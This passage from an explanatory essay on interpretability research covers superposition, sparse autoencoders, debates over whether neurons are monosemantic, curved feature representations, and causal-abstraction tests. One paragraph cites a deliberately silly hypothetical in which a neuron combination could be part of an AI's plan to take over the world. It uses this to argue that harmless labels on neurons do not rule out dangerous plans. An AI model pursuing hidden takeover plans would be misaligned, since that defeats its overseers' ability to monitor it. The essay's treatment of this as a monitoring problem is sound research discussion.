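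But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other causes, the simplest of which is a rotation. Suppose two neurons store two features. One feature adds 0.71 to both neurons, and the other adds 0.71 to the first neuron and subtracts 0.71 from the second. Both neurons respond to both features, so neither can be labeled with a single feature. But the two directions are perpendicular, so a later layer can read each feature perfectly even when both are active. There are no more features than neurons, and researchers only need to look along the diagonals to find them.

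### Features as directions

These examples all rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks encode features as directions, or linear subspaces, of activation space. In the simplest version, the activations *a* at some point in the network are approximately

$$a \approx b + f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + f_3d_3 + \dots$$

where each *d* is the fixed direction of a feature, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active on the current input, and *b* is a constant. A neuron is a special case, a direction that lies along one axis.

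We can write any vector as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, so the formula means little by itself. The hypothesis is informative about the network only if the same directions apply to all inputs, only a few of them are active at once, and later layers use them.

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes weaker and stronger forms of the hypothesis. In a weak form, networks encode some features as directions but may also work in other ways. In the strong form, the whole computation consists of such features. If the strong form were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. But people could understand the catalogue only if the features also meant something to them, and many might not.

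Most of the evidence supports only the weak form. Probes often find a direction that predicts a property, and adding a direction to a model's activations can change its output in the expected way. But these results don't show that the rest of the activations is also a sum of directions. Some concepts seem to need a curve through several dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network uses superposition, it has more features than neurons, and nobody knows the features' directions in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to find those directions.

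Researchers first run the model on a great deal of text and record its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. Each token gives them one vector, *x*. The autoencoder turns *x* into a much longer list of numbers, *f*:

$$f = \mathrm{relu}(W_e x + b_e)$$

It then tries to rebuild *x* from this list:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + \dots + f_md_m$$

The directions *d* are its learned dictionary, and each has length 1. Training adjusts the dictionary and the other weights to make this loss as small as possible:

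$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_m)$$

The squared term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector. The term with λ penalizes large entries in the list, so most end up at zero. Researchers then collect the texts on which each dictionary item is most active, and people or language models try to label the item.

The triangle shows why the penalty helps. Suppose only B is active, so the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with four items, pointing left, right, up and down, can rebuild this vector perfectly, but its entries add up to 1.37. A dictionary that contains B's own direction needs only a single entry of 1. The penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder towards learning the direction that the network uses.

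But the same penalty can make the autoencoder learn features that the network doesn't have. When A and B are both active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), a vector of length 1. The true description has two entries of 1, which add 2λ to the loss. A new dictionary item pointing at (0.5, 0.87) needs only one entry of 1, which adds λ. If A and B often occur together, the autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by learning a separate item for the pair.

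The penalty also makes some error inevitable, even with a perfect dictionary. With λ = 0.1, the loss for a lone feature of strength 1 is lowest when its entry is 0.95, so the autoencoder slightly understates the feature.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made the method popular. In 2023 its researchers applied it to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Their main dictionary had 4,096 items, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences, and the items were generally much easier to label than the neurons. In 2024 they applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million items. One item was active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for mentions of it in several languages. When the researchers fixed that item's activity at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

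That experiment was good evidence that the item's direction affects what the model writes. The largest dictionary as a whole was much less impressive, since about 65% of its items never became active on the text that the researchers checked. The researchers also found items for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even though the model could list all of them.

### Is the dictionary the network's own?

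Whether a concept counts as one feature or several can depend on the size of the dictionary that the researcher chooses. If each network had a definite list of features, a larger dictionary should contain everything in a smaller one, plus some features that the smaller one missed. Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found that some of the extra items in larger dictionaries were new, but others were finer versions of items that the smaller ones already had. They also trained an autoencoder on the dictionary directions themselves, which split an item for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

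The features an autoencoder finds also depend on chance. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data, varying only the random starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one feedforward part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were common to the different runs. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of the field, likewise reports that different teams' feature maps of the same model disagreed. At most one of these differing lists can be the network's own list of features, though more than one may be useful.

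The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which could leave as much as 35% unexplained. The part that the formula missed in the modular addition network was mostly noise, but the part that dictionaries miss seems to contain something the model uses. When OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million items, the model did only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

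Perhaps the most awkward result comes from sparse autoencoders trained on transformers that had learned nothing because their weights were still random. On a common automatic test, the dictionaries from these transformers often scored about as well as those from trained ones. In this test, one language model writes a label for each dictionary item, and another uses the label to predict when the item will be active.

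Those labels cannot describe anything learned, because a random network has learned nothing. One possible explanation is that the text is already made of sparse features and random layers largely preserve them. An item that is active on the word "Tuesday" is easy to label whether or not the network has learned anything about Tuesdays. Some items from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, so the dictionaries have some value. But a good average score is weak evidence for a dictionary unless one from a random network scores much worse.

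Researchers also disagree about whether sparse autoencoders are better than simpler methods for steering a model's output. AxBench found that even simple baselines outperformed them, but a reply argued that sparse autoencoders can do better. The Stanford linguist Chris Potts includes the exchange in his satirical post *Methodological disaster zone*.

### The cat and car neuron again

Cammarata now thinks that using a second network to study the first may have been unnecessary. On 15 October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay that he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that a network's own neurons are the right things to study.

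His best-known example is the neuron 4e:55. He looked again at the images it responds to, asked what they might have in common, and saw a V shape, which appears in both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he said that seeing this took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

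The pool table is better evidence for the V shape than the cats and cars are, because a detector for cats and cars wouldn't be expected to respond to a pool table. It is less clear that a V shape explains the furry legs that Olah and colleagues reported. The response to the pool table also doesn't show that the neuron detects only V shapes. HeadTopics reports that a revision of the essay on 30 October makes clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars. Synthetic images, like those that helped establish the curve detectors, could show how much of the neuron's response comes from the shape alone. If a plain V on a blank background produced only a weak response, the neuron would have to be detecting something about cats and cars as well.

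Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), quotes Cammarata's claim that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose common to cars, dogs and other objects. The "dog" neurons that carry the car signal in the older evidence may be of this kind. If so, the network moved from detecting cars to detecting poses and did not mix unrelated things to save space.

A fairly direct test is to train the network several times and compare which concepts share neurons. If the packing is arbitrary, as the theory of superposition implies, cars should share neurons with dogs in one run and with something quite different in the next. If cars and dogs share neurons because of a common pose, the same combinations should recur across runs.

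Cammarata calls the more general pattern *recursive generalization*. A neuron first detects one thing, then comes to detect related things, and may then extend to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to some scrambled-looking web addresses and to some Bengali. Cammarata found "pr" words in the decoded addresses and the translated Bengali, though he had first thought the mixture was arbitrary.

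*The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on Cammarata's work, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. These seem unrelated until someone realizes that they are all made in Italy. However, anyone who searches for long enough can find something in common among almost any six things, so the label "made in Italy" would be credible only if it predicted new cases, for example that the neuron would respond to Italian espresso machines and not to German sports cars.

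Even a correct history may not give a neuron one meaning. When the "iy" neuron is active, the text could be about Riyadh or home repairs. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. Several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata answers that the network treats such meanings as similar. He has also come to think that whether a neuron has one meaning is "almost the wrong question", and that it is better to ask what the neuron lets through and what it keeps out. That seems reasonable for somebody who wants to know how the network is organized. But somebody monitoring the model for dangerous plans needs to know which of the neuron's meanings is present now, so Nanda's objection is strong for that purpose.

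Cammarata attributes much of the remaining difficulty in interpreting neurons to old network designs. He says that architectural problems made InceptionV1's later layers overflow, and that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He finds that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret with ordinary later improvements to the design and no change in the size of the model or its training data.

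*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a change to the formula that neurons use. The change raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what they represent from 35% to 60%. But it may also have hidden other features and made them even harder to interpret, and a high share of readable neurons would not reveal this.

### From 1.7% to 90%

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron *poles* have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. According to Mowshowitz, Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

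A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. The activity of the hidden units in the eleven-weight network cannot go below zero, so they have only a positive pole. A neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two numbers computed from its input, and the product can have either sign. A negative value pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction from a positive one. The same neuron can therefore respond to one thing at its positive pole and to something else at its negative pole.

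The result depends on whether one counts neurons or poles. A neuron with one job at each end has two jobs, but the audit counts it as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two ends of a neuron are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one main job at each end. The remaining 2–4% of poles is also a large number in absolute terms, roughly 65,000 to 130,000, because Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles.

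Many reports compare the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from a similar project that Cammarata worked on at OpenAI in 2023. That project studied GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model with 307,200 neurons. For each neuron, GPT-4 wrote an explanation based on text where the neuron was active, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text. For about 5,200 neurons, or 1.7%, the predictions scored above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

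HeadTopics notes that this was the project's most generous measure. It scored the predictions on a mixture of random text and text on which the neuron was especially active. On random text alone, only about 0.2% of neurons passed. Changing the scoring thus cut the share of "interpretable" neurons to about a seventh, with the same model and the same method of explaining it.

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, units and tests. Mowshowitz, who thinks well of the essay, also warns that they are not directly comparable.

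Hindustan Times gives a better comparison because it returns to the same model, GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools on a random sample of 500 neurons, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The rise from 1.7% must therefore come from better explanations, an easier standard or both, rather than from a newer, cleaner network. Scoring the new explanations with the old prediction test could separate the two causes.

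The new figures are hard to check for now. HeadTopics notes that they depend on where the audit sets its thresholds and that the work has not been peer reviewed. The technical companion paper had not yet been released when IBTimes UK reported on the essay.

### What a label can leave out

Even if 90% of poles have one main job, the network could still be using superposition. Suppose it spreads a feature evenly over 100 neurons, adding 0.1 to each. If a neuron's main job adds 1, the feature's signal in that neuron is ten times weaker, and someone looking at the texts that activate the neuron most would probably never notice it. But a later layer that reads along the feature's direction, which has length 1, still gets the full signal of 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

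The audit counts against one version of superposition, in which a neuron's strongest responses are to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues thought InceptionV1 stored cars among its dog detectors in roughly this way. The audit is much weaker evidence about features that activate each neuron only faintly.

Nanda has a related worry, that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In an example Hindustan Times attributes to him, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but harmless labels on two neurons don't establish that the combination is harmless. He called the essay interesting but, as IBTimes UK quotes him, "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

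Other critics doubt the result changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Potts considers it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the post gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

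Hilton's number covers a model's inner workings as a whole, while Cammarata's counts poles with a main job, so the two are compatible. Somebody could label every neuron in a network and still not know how the weights combine them into an answer. Potts's word "hunch" is fair for the broader theory but a bit harsh on the V shape, whose predictions anyone can test on InceptionV1. Cammarata expects labels to make the rest easier, since each one limits what its neighbours could mean, as in a crossword. But he says it is highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

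Neurons are also only part of a transformer. They sit in the feedforward parts, where each neuron's value passes through its own nonlinear step, so there is some reason to expect them to work as separate units. The residual stream has no such step. In most current designs, we could rotate its axes and adjust the weights to match without changing any output, so there is little reason to expect a single entry to mean anything. To interpret the residual stream, researchers still have to look for directions or larger subspaces. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes the feedforward parts as already fairly sparse and tractable in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, but he expects the residual stream and attention each to need their own tools.

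## What if a concept is not a single direction?

In the simplest version of the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has one direction, and the activations show how strongly the feature is present. This suits a feature like Arabic script, which a text either contains or doesn't. It is less clear how one direction could represent the day of the week, which cycles through seven values.

Researchers who call a representation "non-linear" can mean several things. The feature may be *curved*, with its values spread along a circle or another bent line. The network may use a *magnitude code*, in which the same direction means one thing when the activations are large and another when they are small. Or a property may be readable only with a non-linear function, because no weighted sum of the activations reveals it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines non-linear superposition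 in this last sense.

A linear probe can fail to decode a property of just two activations. Suppose the activations *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, and the property holds when exactly one of them is 1. It then holds at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not at (0, 0) or (1, 1). Any linear probe's outputs at the first two points have the same sum as its outputs at the last two, so they can't be above a threshold at both of the first and below it at both of the last. One extra hidden unit solves the problem, because a + b − 2 relu(a + b − 1) is 1 when the property holds and 0 otherwise.

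### The weekday circle

Number the days from Sunday (0) to Saturday (6), and put day *k* on a circle of radius 1 at the angle 2πk/7:

| Day | *k* | First axis, cos(2πk/7) | Second axis, sin(2πk/7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Monday | 1 | 0.623 | 0.782 |
| Tuesday | 2 | −0.223 | 0.975 |
| Wednesday | 3 | −0.901 | 0.434 |
| Thursday | 4 | −0.901 | −0.434 |
| Friday | 5 | −0.223 | −0.975 |
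| Saturday | 6 | 0.623 | −0.782 |

The first axis has the same value for Monday and Saturday (0.623), for Tuesday and Friday, and for Wednesday and Thursday. The second axis has a different value for each day, but it puts Wednesday between Sunday and Monday. Together, the two axes separate all seven days and keep consecutive days next to each other. Although the feature is curved, a linear probe can detect any one day. A probe pointing at Monday gives 1 for Monday and at most 0.623 for any other day.

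The circle also makes it easy to add days by adding angles, as the modular addition network does with numbers. Moving *d* days ahead rotates the point by *d* sevenths of a turn. For example, moving three days ahead from Friday rotates the point from (−0.223, −0.975) to (0.623, 0.782), which is Monday.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles like this in real language models by grouping sparse autoencoder items that point in similar directions. GPT-2 had circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, and Mistral 7B had them for weekdays and months. They counted a feature as two-dimensional only if they could not split it into two independent features, as a location splits into latitude and longitude, or into two features that never occur together.

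They then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. To test whether the models used the circle, the researchers moved the starting day's activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore held nearly all the information about the starting day that later layers used. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, about as many as it would by guessing.

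### Numbers on a helix

Numbers need a more elaborate shape, because they have repeating last digits but also keep getting larger. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights on sums of two numbers below 100. They fitted the activations for a number *a* with the formula

$$h(a) \approx C\left[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100$$

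where *C* is a table of fitted weights that places these nine terms in activation space. The circle with T = 10 goes round once every ten numbers and so gives the last digit, while the circle with T = 2 separates odd from even. A straight line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalized helix.

They tested the formula by patching: they replaced the activation for one number in a prompt with the formula's prediction for another, then measured how much the score of the new correct sum rose. In the model GPT-J, the score rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the real activation and 3.09 with a polynomial. The helix worked less well on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, where a general-purpose compression of the activations did better. The models probably store something about numbers that the formula misses.

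The models seem to add by combining angles, much as the modular addition network did. On the circle with T = 10, 36 is at six tenths of a turn and 48 is at eight tenths. Adding these gives 1.4 turns, which ends at the same point as 0.4 turns and so gives 4, the last digit of 84.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds months using its ordinary number circles, not its circle of twelve months. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into any question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from month questions into ordinary sums, the model output the expected total in more than 60% of cases (counting answers that were too large by exactly 100), and never a month. Even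 when the model got a month question wrong, such as the month twenty months after October, copying revealed the right total 63% of the time. In those cases, the model added correctly but failed to convert the total, such as 30, into the right month.

This is compatible with the weekday interventions. They changed the starting day, which changes the answer whether the model then rotates a circle or adds ordinary numbers. But someone who had found the month circle and knew how the modular addition network works would naturally have guessed the wrong algorithm.

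### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

The days of the week occupy only seven points on the circle. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the points in between also have meaning, because the activation for "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B. As they moved an activation along the curve, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line between two days, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours.

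Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the smoothness depends on where researchers intervene. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened at layer 28 of 32, after which the model does little more than produce its answer. When Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2, the output barely changed near each weekday but changed rapidly between weekdays.

They also tested whether the gaps between days on the circle have a meaning. Stating the time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as the time of day did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that could refer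 to either of two days moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than from one day towards the other.

They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. The time-of-day test is the most convincing part because it shows that the model stores this information elsewhere. The result at layer 2 depends on the less certain assumption that naturally occurring activations are insensitive to small changes. Weekdays are also discrete, so the conclusion may not apply to colours or temperatures.

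### Counting characters

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, can continue a text that has a fixed line width and break the lines in the right places, although it receives only tokens, with no visual layout. To do this, it has to track how many characters are already on the line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

A linear probe can predict a quantity accurately even when the model does not store it along a single direction. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe on an early layer accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the character count. But when they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Replacing only the part of an activation in those six dimensions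 with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line.

A single direction would represent 150 counts poorly. Either neighbouring counts would be so close together that noise would blur them, or the largest counts would need very long vectors, and normalization removes differences in length anyway. On a curve, the vectors for all the counts can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish.

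The curve also lets the model detect that a line is nearly full. An attention head rotates the curve for the character count so that each count lines up with a line width slightly larger than itself. Their dot product is then large only when a few characters remain. If the count and the width were single numbers, their product would keep growing as the count rose, with no peak near the end of the line. Several heads do this with slightly different offsets, and together they give a more precise estimate of the space left.

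### How a sparse autoencoder tiles a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through ten dictionary items. One was active when the line had about 35 to 55 characters, another when it had about 45 to 65, and so on. Researchers call this *tiling*, because each item covers a short stretch of the curve and overlaps with its neighbors.

A sparse autoencoder has an incentive to do this. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has *n* items pointing in evenly spaced directions. To rebuild a point halfway between two neighbouring items, the autoencoder must use both, and their entries add up to 1/cos(180°/n):

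| Dictionary items on the circle | Sum of entries at the halfway point |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.414 |
| 8 | 1.082 |
| 24 | 1.009 |

The training penalty is proportional to this sum, so every extra item lowers the loss a little. The network still has only one circular feature, but someone labelling the items one by one would count 24 features.

Extra items on a curve can also take the place of items for rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They assumed that the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a curve covered by *n* items falls in proportion to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, then doubling a large dictionary roughly doubles the number of features it finds. If β is smaller, the number of features found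 by a dictionary of *N* items grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve and all the others were simple directions. A dictionary of 100 million items found only 3 million features, so about 97 million items went to that curve.

Nobody knows the values of α and β for real models, and Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders have this problem. They found that their autoencoders stopped tiling early when the points varied in their distance from the centre. The points on the circles in GPT-2 vary in this way, so the problem may be much milder in practice than in the simulation.

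*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined what autoencoders do with curves in a real model. Ideally, an autoencoder would *capture* a curve, meaning it would use the same few items everywhere on it, about as many as the curve has dimensions. The researchers first tried artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. Dictionaries of 512 items captured the shapes best when about four items could be active at once. With a lower limit, unrelated shapes had to share items, and with a higher one, each shape was spread over many redundant items.

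They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. On average, these autoencoders did not capture the curves. Adding items kept improving the reconstruction of a curve long after the items outnumbered the dimensions. For years, many items were active only when the year ended in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. A researcher who looked at one such item would learn little about how the model represents time.

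Researchers can try to group the items that together represent a concept. Engels and colleagues grouped items that point in similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this often fails, because items on distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. They had more success grouping items by which ones tend to be active together and which exclude each other. This recovered curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for measurement error in scientific writing. They regard this grouping as a workaround, because items that contribute to several concepts interfere with it.

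Tiling may explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries trained from different random weights, because there are many equally good ways to cut a circle into arcs. But if Gupta and colleagues are right that the model has seven separate states, a dictionary with one item for each weekday describes it better than a smooth circle does.

### A sequence stored by size

Magnitude codes are harder for linear methods to find. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. The networks had to hold the sequence in a single vector. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and encoded its position in the size of its contribution to the vector.

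An invented example with two symbols shows how this can work. Let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and multiply the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

$$1 \times (1, 0) + 0.1 \times (0, 1) + 0.01 \times (1, 0) = (1.01,\ 0.1)$$

To decode it, the network finds the largest contribution, A, and outputs it. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), where B is now the largest. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), which is A again. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the network has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next one.

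They didn't find this code at first. They looked for a separate linear subspace for each position, and then for each pair of neighbouring symbols. They tested these ideas by changing symbols in the stored vector and checking whether the network repeated the new sequence correctly. Only afterwards did they try adding and subtracting symbols at the right scale for each position:

| Units in the network | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Symbols at different scales |
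|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the 64-unit network, linear methods missed almost everything, although the network repeated 97% of sequences perfectly. An ordinary non-linear probe that read the whole sequence at once also failed. The probes that succeeded removed each symbol before reading the next.

The last column also shows why one successful intervention doesn't establish how a network stores something. Changing symbols by scale worked 94% of the time in the largest networks, even though these had a separate subspace for every position. The evidence for a magnitude code in the small networks is strong because the linear alternatives failed there.

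The small networks had only 64 dimensions, too few to give each of the 270 combinations of thirty symbols and nine positions its own perpendicular direction. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models face a similar shortage of dimensions because they pack so many features into the residual stream. But they did not test any transformers, and a code that must be read in order would be useless for information that a model needs to look up in any order.

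### What is left of the linear hypothesis?

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can accept the curves without giving up much. Each curve lies in a small linear subspace, so they can replace the single direction of each feature with a few directions:

$$a \approx b + V_1z_1 + V_2z_2 + V_3z_3 + \dots$$

Here each *V* is a small set of directions, and each *z* gives a position in the subspace those directions span, such as a point on the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues agree with this reading. They call their circles linear because the circles lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

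This reply covers the weekday and month circles, the number helix and the character counts. Researchers found all of them with linear methods, and interventions on their subspaces had the predicted effects. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) likewise uses a linear map to find the subspace that contains a curve. The revised hypothesis is still informative as long as the subspaces are small. Any set of activations lies in some linear subspace, if only the whole space, but six or nine dimensions out of several thousand is a substantial restriction.

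This revision makes interpretation harder, because a list of directions is no longer a list of concepts. Someone who knows the six dimensions of the character count still has to find the curve inside them, and may then have to work out, as with the weekdays, whether the points between the known values mean anything.

The reply doesn't cover the onion code. Every position uses the same directions, so no subspace contains the second symbol without the others. The vector from the invented example can be written as 1.01 × A + 0.1 × B, which looks like the linear formula. But the 1.01 records that A came first and third, with each fact in a different decimal place, rather than how strongly A is present. The onion code is a counterexample to the claim that networks always use linear codes, though so far it has been found only in small recurrent networks on a toy task.

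The reply also doesn't cover properties that can only be computed from the activations with a non-linear function, such as whether exactly one of two activations is 1. A later layer may compute such a property and represent it as a direction, and a linear probe will then find it. A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the network hasn't computed the property yet. Researchers can use non-linear probes instead, but a powerful probe may compute the property itself even if the network never does. If researchers allow any function to translate activations into meanings, even interventions can't rule out a wrong explanation.

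## Can the evidence single out one algorithm?

Probes can find information that a network never uses, so researchers turned to interventions. They change an activation and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. *Causal abstraction* formalizes this test. One network can pass it for several algorithms, including some that the network clearly does not run, so passing does not prove that the network runs a particular algorithm.

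*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three algorithms for a task in which a network receives four values and must output whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The first algorithm works out whether x₁ = x₂ and whether x₃ = x₄, then compares the two results. The second works out only whether x₁ = x₂ and does everything else in a single step. The third copies x₁ and computes the answer from the copy and the other three values.

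All three algorithms give the same answer on every input, so we can't tell from the network's outputs which one it uses. But the algorithms store different intermediate results, and we can test for those.

### Swapping a value between two runs

The following network adapts an example from Geiger, Harding and Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). Its inputs are each 0 or 1, and its first layer has four hidden units:

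$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$$
$$h_3 = \mathrm{relu}(x_3 - x_4) \qquad h_4 = \mathrm{relu}(x_4 - x_3)$$

The later layers combine them into

$$s = |(h_1 + h_2) - (h_3 + h_4)| - 0.99(h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4)$$

and the network answers yes if *s* is zero or less. When a pair matches, its two units are both 0. When it doesn't, one of them is 1. So *s* is 0 if both pairs match, −1.98 if neither does, and 0.01 if only one does.

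To test whether a network uses a particular algorithm, we need an *alignment map*, which matches each of the algorithm's values to the part of the network that holds it. Suppose the proposed algorithm works out both equalities and then compares them. Then h₁ and h₂ could hold the answer to "is x₁ = x₂?", with two zeros meaning yes, and h₃ and h₄ could do the same for the other pair.

Then we run the network on two inputs, called the *base* and the *source*, and run the base again with h₁ and h₂ copied from the source. We make the matching swap in the algorithm by copying its value for "x₁ = x₂". If the alignment is right, both should give the same answer:

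| | Base: 0, 1, 1, 0 | Source: 1, 1, 0, 1 | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂ | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| h₃, h₄ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| *s* | −1.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Network's answer | yes | no | no |
| Algorithm: x₁ = x₂? | no | yes | yes |
| Algorithm: x₃ = x₄? | no | no | no |
| Algorithm's answer | yes | no | no |

Finally, we repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. This network has 16 possible inputs, which give 256 pairs of base and source, and it agrees with the algorithm on all of them. The test can also reject a bad alignment. If we had wrongly assumed that h₁ alone holds the first equality, the two would have agreed on only 176 pairs, or 69%.

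The algorithm that computes only whether x₁ = x₂ also scores 100% here, using the same two units. This is consistent with the first result, because it describes the same computation in less detail. The algorithm that copies x₁ fails at this layer. When x₁ = x₂, h₁ and h₂ are both 0 whether the inputs are both 0 or both 1, so the layer has lost the value of x₁, which the algorithm needs.

### When the map does the work

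Trained networks rarely keep each value in its own units. Researchers therefore use a more general alignment map, a one-to-one function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers between runs, reverse the function to recover activations, and let the network continue. *Distributed alignment search* keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the map so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

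The map is usually a rotation, which suits networks that encode features as directions or linear subspaces. But the definition of causal abstraction also allows other functions, and the codes found in small recurrent networks give some reason to consider them.

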